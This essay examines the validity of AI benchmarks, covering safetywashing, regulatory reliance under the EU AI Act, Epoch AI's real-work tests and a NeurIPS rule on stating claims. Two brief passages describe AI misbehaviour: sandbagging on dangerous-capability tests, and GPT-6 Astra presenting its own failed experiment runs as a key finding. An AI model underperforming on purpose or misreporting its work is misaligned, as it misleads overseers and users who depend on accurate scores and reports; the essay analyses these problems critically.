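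Other reviews have found similar weaknesses. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) checked 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices, from design to maintenance. Quality varied widely, and most benchmarks neither reported statistical significance nor made their results easy to replicate. Many of these practices concern whether a benchmark is well built and usable, so a benchmark could follow most of them and still measure the wrong thing. More recently, Epoch AI began publishing verdicts on individual benchmarks. In one October batch, it rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked enough information to judge another four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate an overall rate, but outsiders evidently often lack the information to check a benchmark.

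Peer review has not prevented these problems. Bean and colleagues reviewed papers from NeurIPS and other proceedings and found that nearly every one had a weakness in at least one area.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

Safety is hard to measure because a model's general ability can affect its score on almost any safety test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared the scores of dozens of chat models on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks were highly correlated with capability. A company could therefore build a more capable model in the usual way and advertise its higher safety score as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing.

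Suppose that, across many models, the safety score rises by half a point for every point of capability. A new model that gains ten points of capability would then be expected to gain five points of safety from capability alone. If it gained nine, the extra four would be some evidence that its developers had found a way to make models safer. Ren and colleagues want research to aim at gains of this kind, which they call differential safety progress.

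A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. For example, a benchmark might test whether a model gives dangerous medical advice. More capable models may know more medicine and so give less dangerous advice, in which case the correlation would be high and the improvement real. A patient has no reason to care whether safety research or more training data improved the advice. The score would support the claim that a new model gives safer medical advice, but not the claim that the company's safety research had worked.

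The score would also not support the claim that the model is safer overall. The greater ability that improves its medical advice may also help someone plan a cyberattack. A benchmark that covers only the first effect leaves out much of what most people mean by safety, a problem called construct underrepresentation.

Choosing benchmarks that correlate weakly with capability doesn't solve the problem. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality, since a test that awarded points at random would have no correlation with capability. The correlations also depend on which models the researchers included, and they could change as developers train newer models in different ways. It would be more informative to compare models of equal capability and check whether those with better safety scores cause fewer problems in use.

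Regulators have begun to rely on such scores. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by researchers at the European Commission, explains that under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks and whether systems in high-risk uses are accurate and secure enough. If a safety test mostly tracked capability, the most capable models would tend to pass it most easily. The review also warns of sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on a test, for instance because someone has programmed it to. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities would then be falsely reassuring.

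### An index of benchmarks and a test of office work

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It also tests models on tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Staff grade the results by the standard they apply to one another's work. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks in October.

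*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models. The two in the title lead the index, but none of the six met the standard for employees.

First place on the index means only that a model did better than its rivals on benchmarks. An employer wants to know whether the model's work is good enough to use. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, handing a job to a model is a decision, and it needs more support than a high index score.

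A combined index can hide differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it 164 to 167 in software engineering. Small gaps on the index are also unstable. Lee gives Fable 5.1 an index score of 164, while Epoch's October newsletter gave it 166.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give three reasons why benchmark scores outpace models' practical usefulness. Benchmarks often measure progress against earlier models instead of against people, they tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for them. In Epoch's own tests, the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. GPT-6 Astra, asked to run a small experiment, set a limit so low that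 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A benchmark that checked only whether the code ran would not have detected this mistake.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest averages in October, at 65% each. This means their work met 65% of the grading criteria, not that they can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if a person had submitted it.

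The work tasks are also a benchmark, and a small one. If the gap between two models varied across the 11 October tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is only a guess, the margin of error on the average gap would be about 13 points. Two models that both averaged 65% could therefore differ noticeably on a larger sample of the same work. The tasks also come from one small research organisation and reflect its preferences in charts.

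Other tests of professional work use quite different tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, though they found it weak at software engineering. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate, where they expect advanced AI to matter less. "Real work" therefore needs defining as much as "reasoning" does. Epoch's results support the claim that none of the six models met Epoch's standard on a sample of its own work, but they don't establish how useful those models would be to a law firm.

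### Whether stating the claim is enough

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a four-step procedure, which is to define the conclusion, specify the conditions it depends on, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrow the conclusion to fit. The 2026 NeurIPS rule on stating claims and assumptions is close to the first two steps. It is weaker on the last two, although reviewers may ask for evidence.

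Requiring authors to state their claims addresses part of Raji and colleagues' complaint, because it makes it harder to let readers assume that a benchmark measures language understanding in general. But authors can also comply by stating a very broad claim, adding a few limits and leaving reviewers to object. Most papers that Bean and colleagues examined already defined the ability they tested, but fewer than a third compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and only 16% reported uncertainty or used a statistical test. The requirement doesn't directly improve either figure.

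*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) tells reviewers to expect authors to identify what they want to measure, explain how each metric relates to it, and discuss the reliability and construct validity of every benchmark they use. It also warns that a benchmark's popularity does not make it valid. Missing information about metrics or baselines usually leads to a request for revision instead of rejection. This is fair to authors, but a yearly conference may not have time for revisions.

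The guidelines also apply to people who use benchmarks, whereas the NeurIPS requirement applies only to papers in one track. This narrow scope is the requirement's most serious limitation, because the people who exaggerate a score often did not make the test. A company announcing a model can quote a GSM8K result as proof of reasoning, whatever the dataset's makers wrote. The makers of Labeled Faces in the Wild issued their warning only after companies had begun to advertise their scores. A clear statement in the original paper would at least give journalists, regulators and reviewers something to cite against such an announcement.

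The track can do more about older benchmarks, because it now invites papers on when and why existing ones fail. A study of whether a popular safety test predicts harm in actual use would qualify without any new data. Such studies could supply the evidence that the benchmarks' makers left out, if people are willing to spend months testing someone else's benchmark.

NeurIPS could strengthen its rule with little extra work by asking authors to name a result that would count against their claim. For example, the makers of a reasoning test might say that their claim would fail if models did much worse on reworded questions of the same difficulty. Reviewers could then ask whether they had checked for this. Researchers could find out whether the current rule has helped by using Bean and colleagues' questions to assess the papers that the track accepted in September 2026 and comparing the answers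 with those for its papers from 2022 to 2024.
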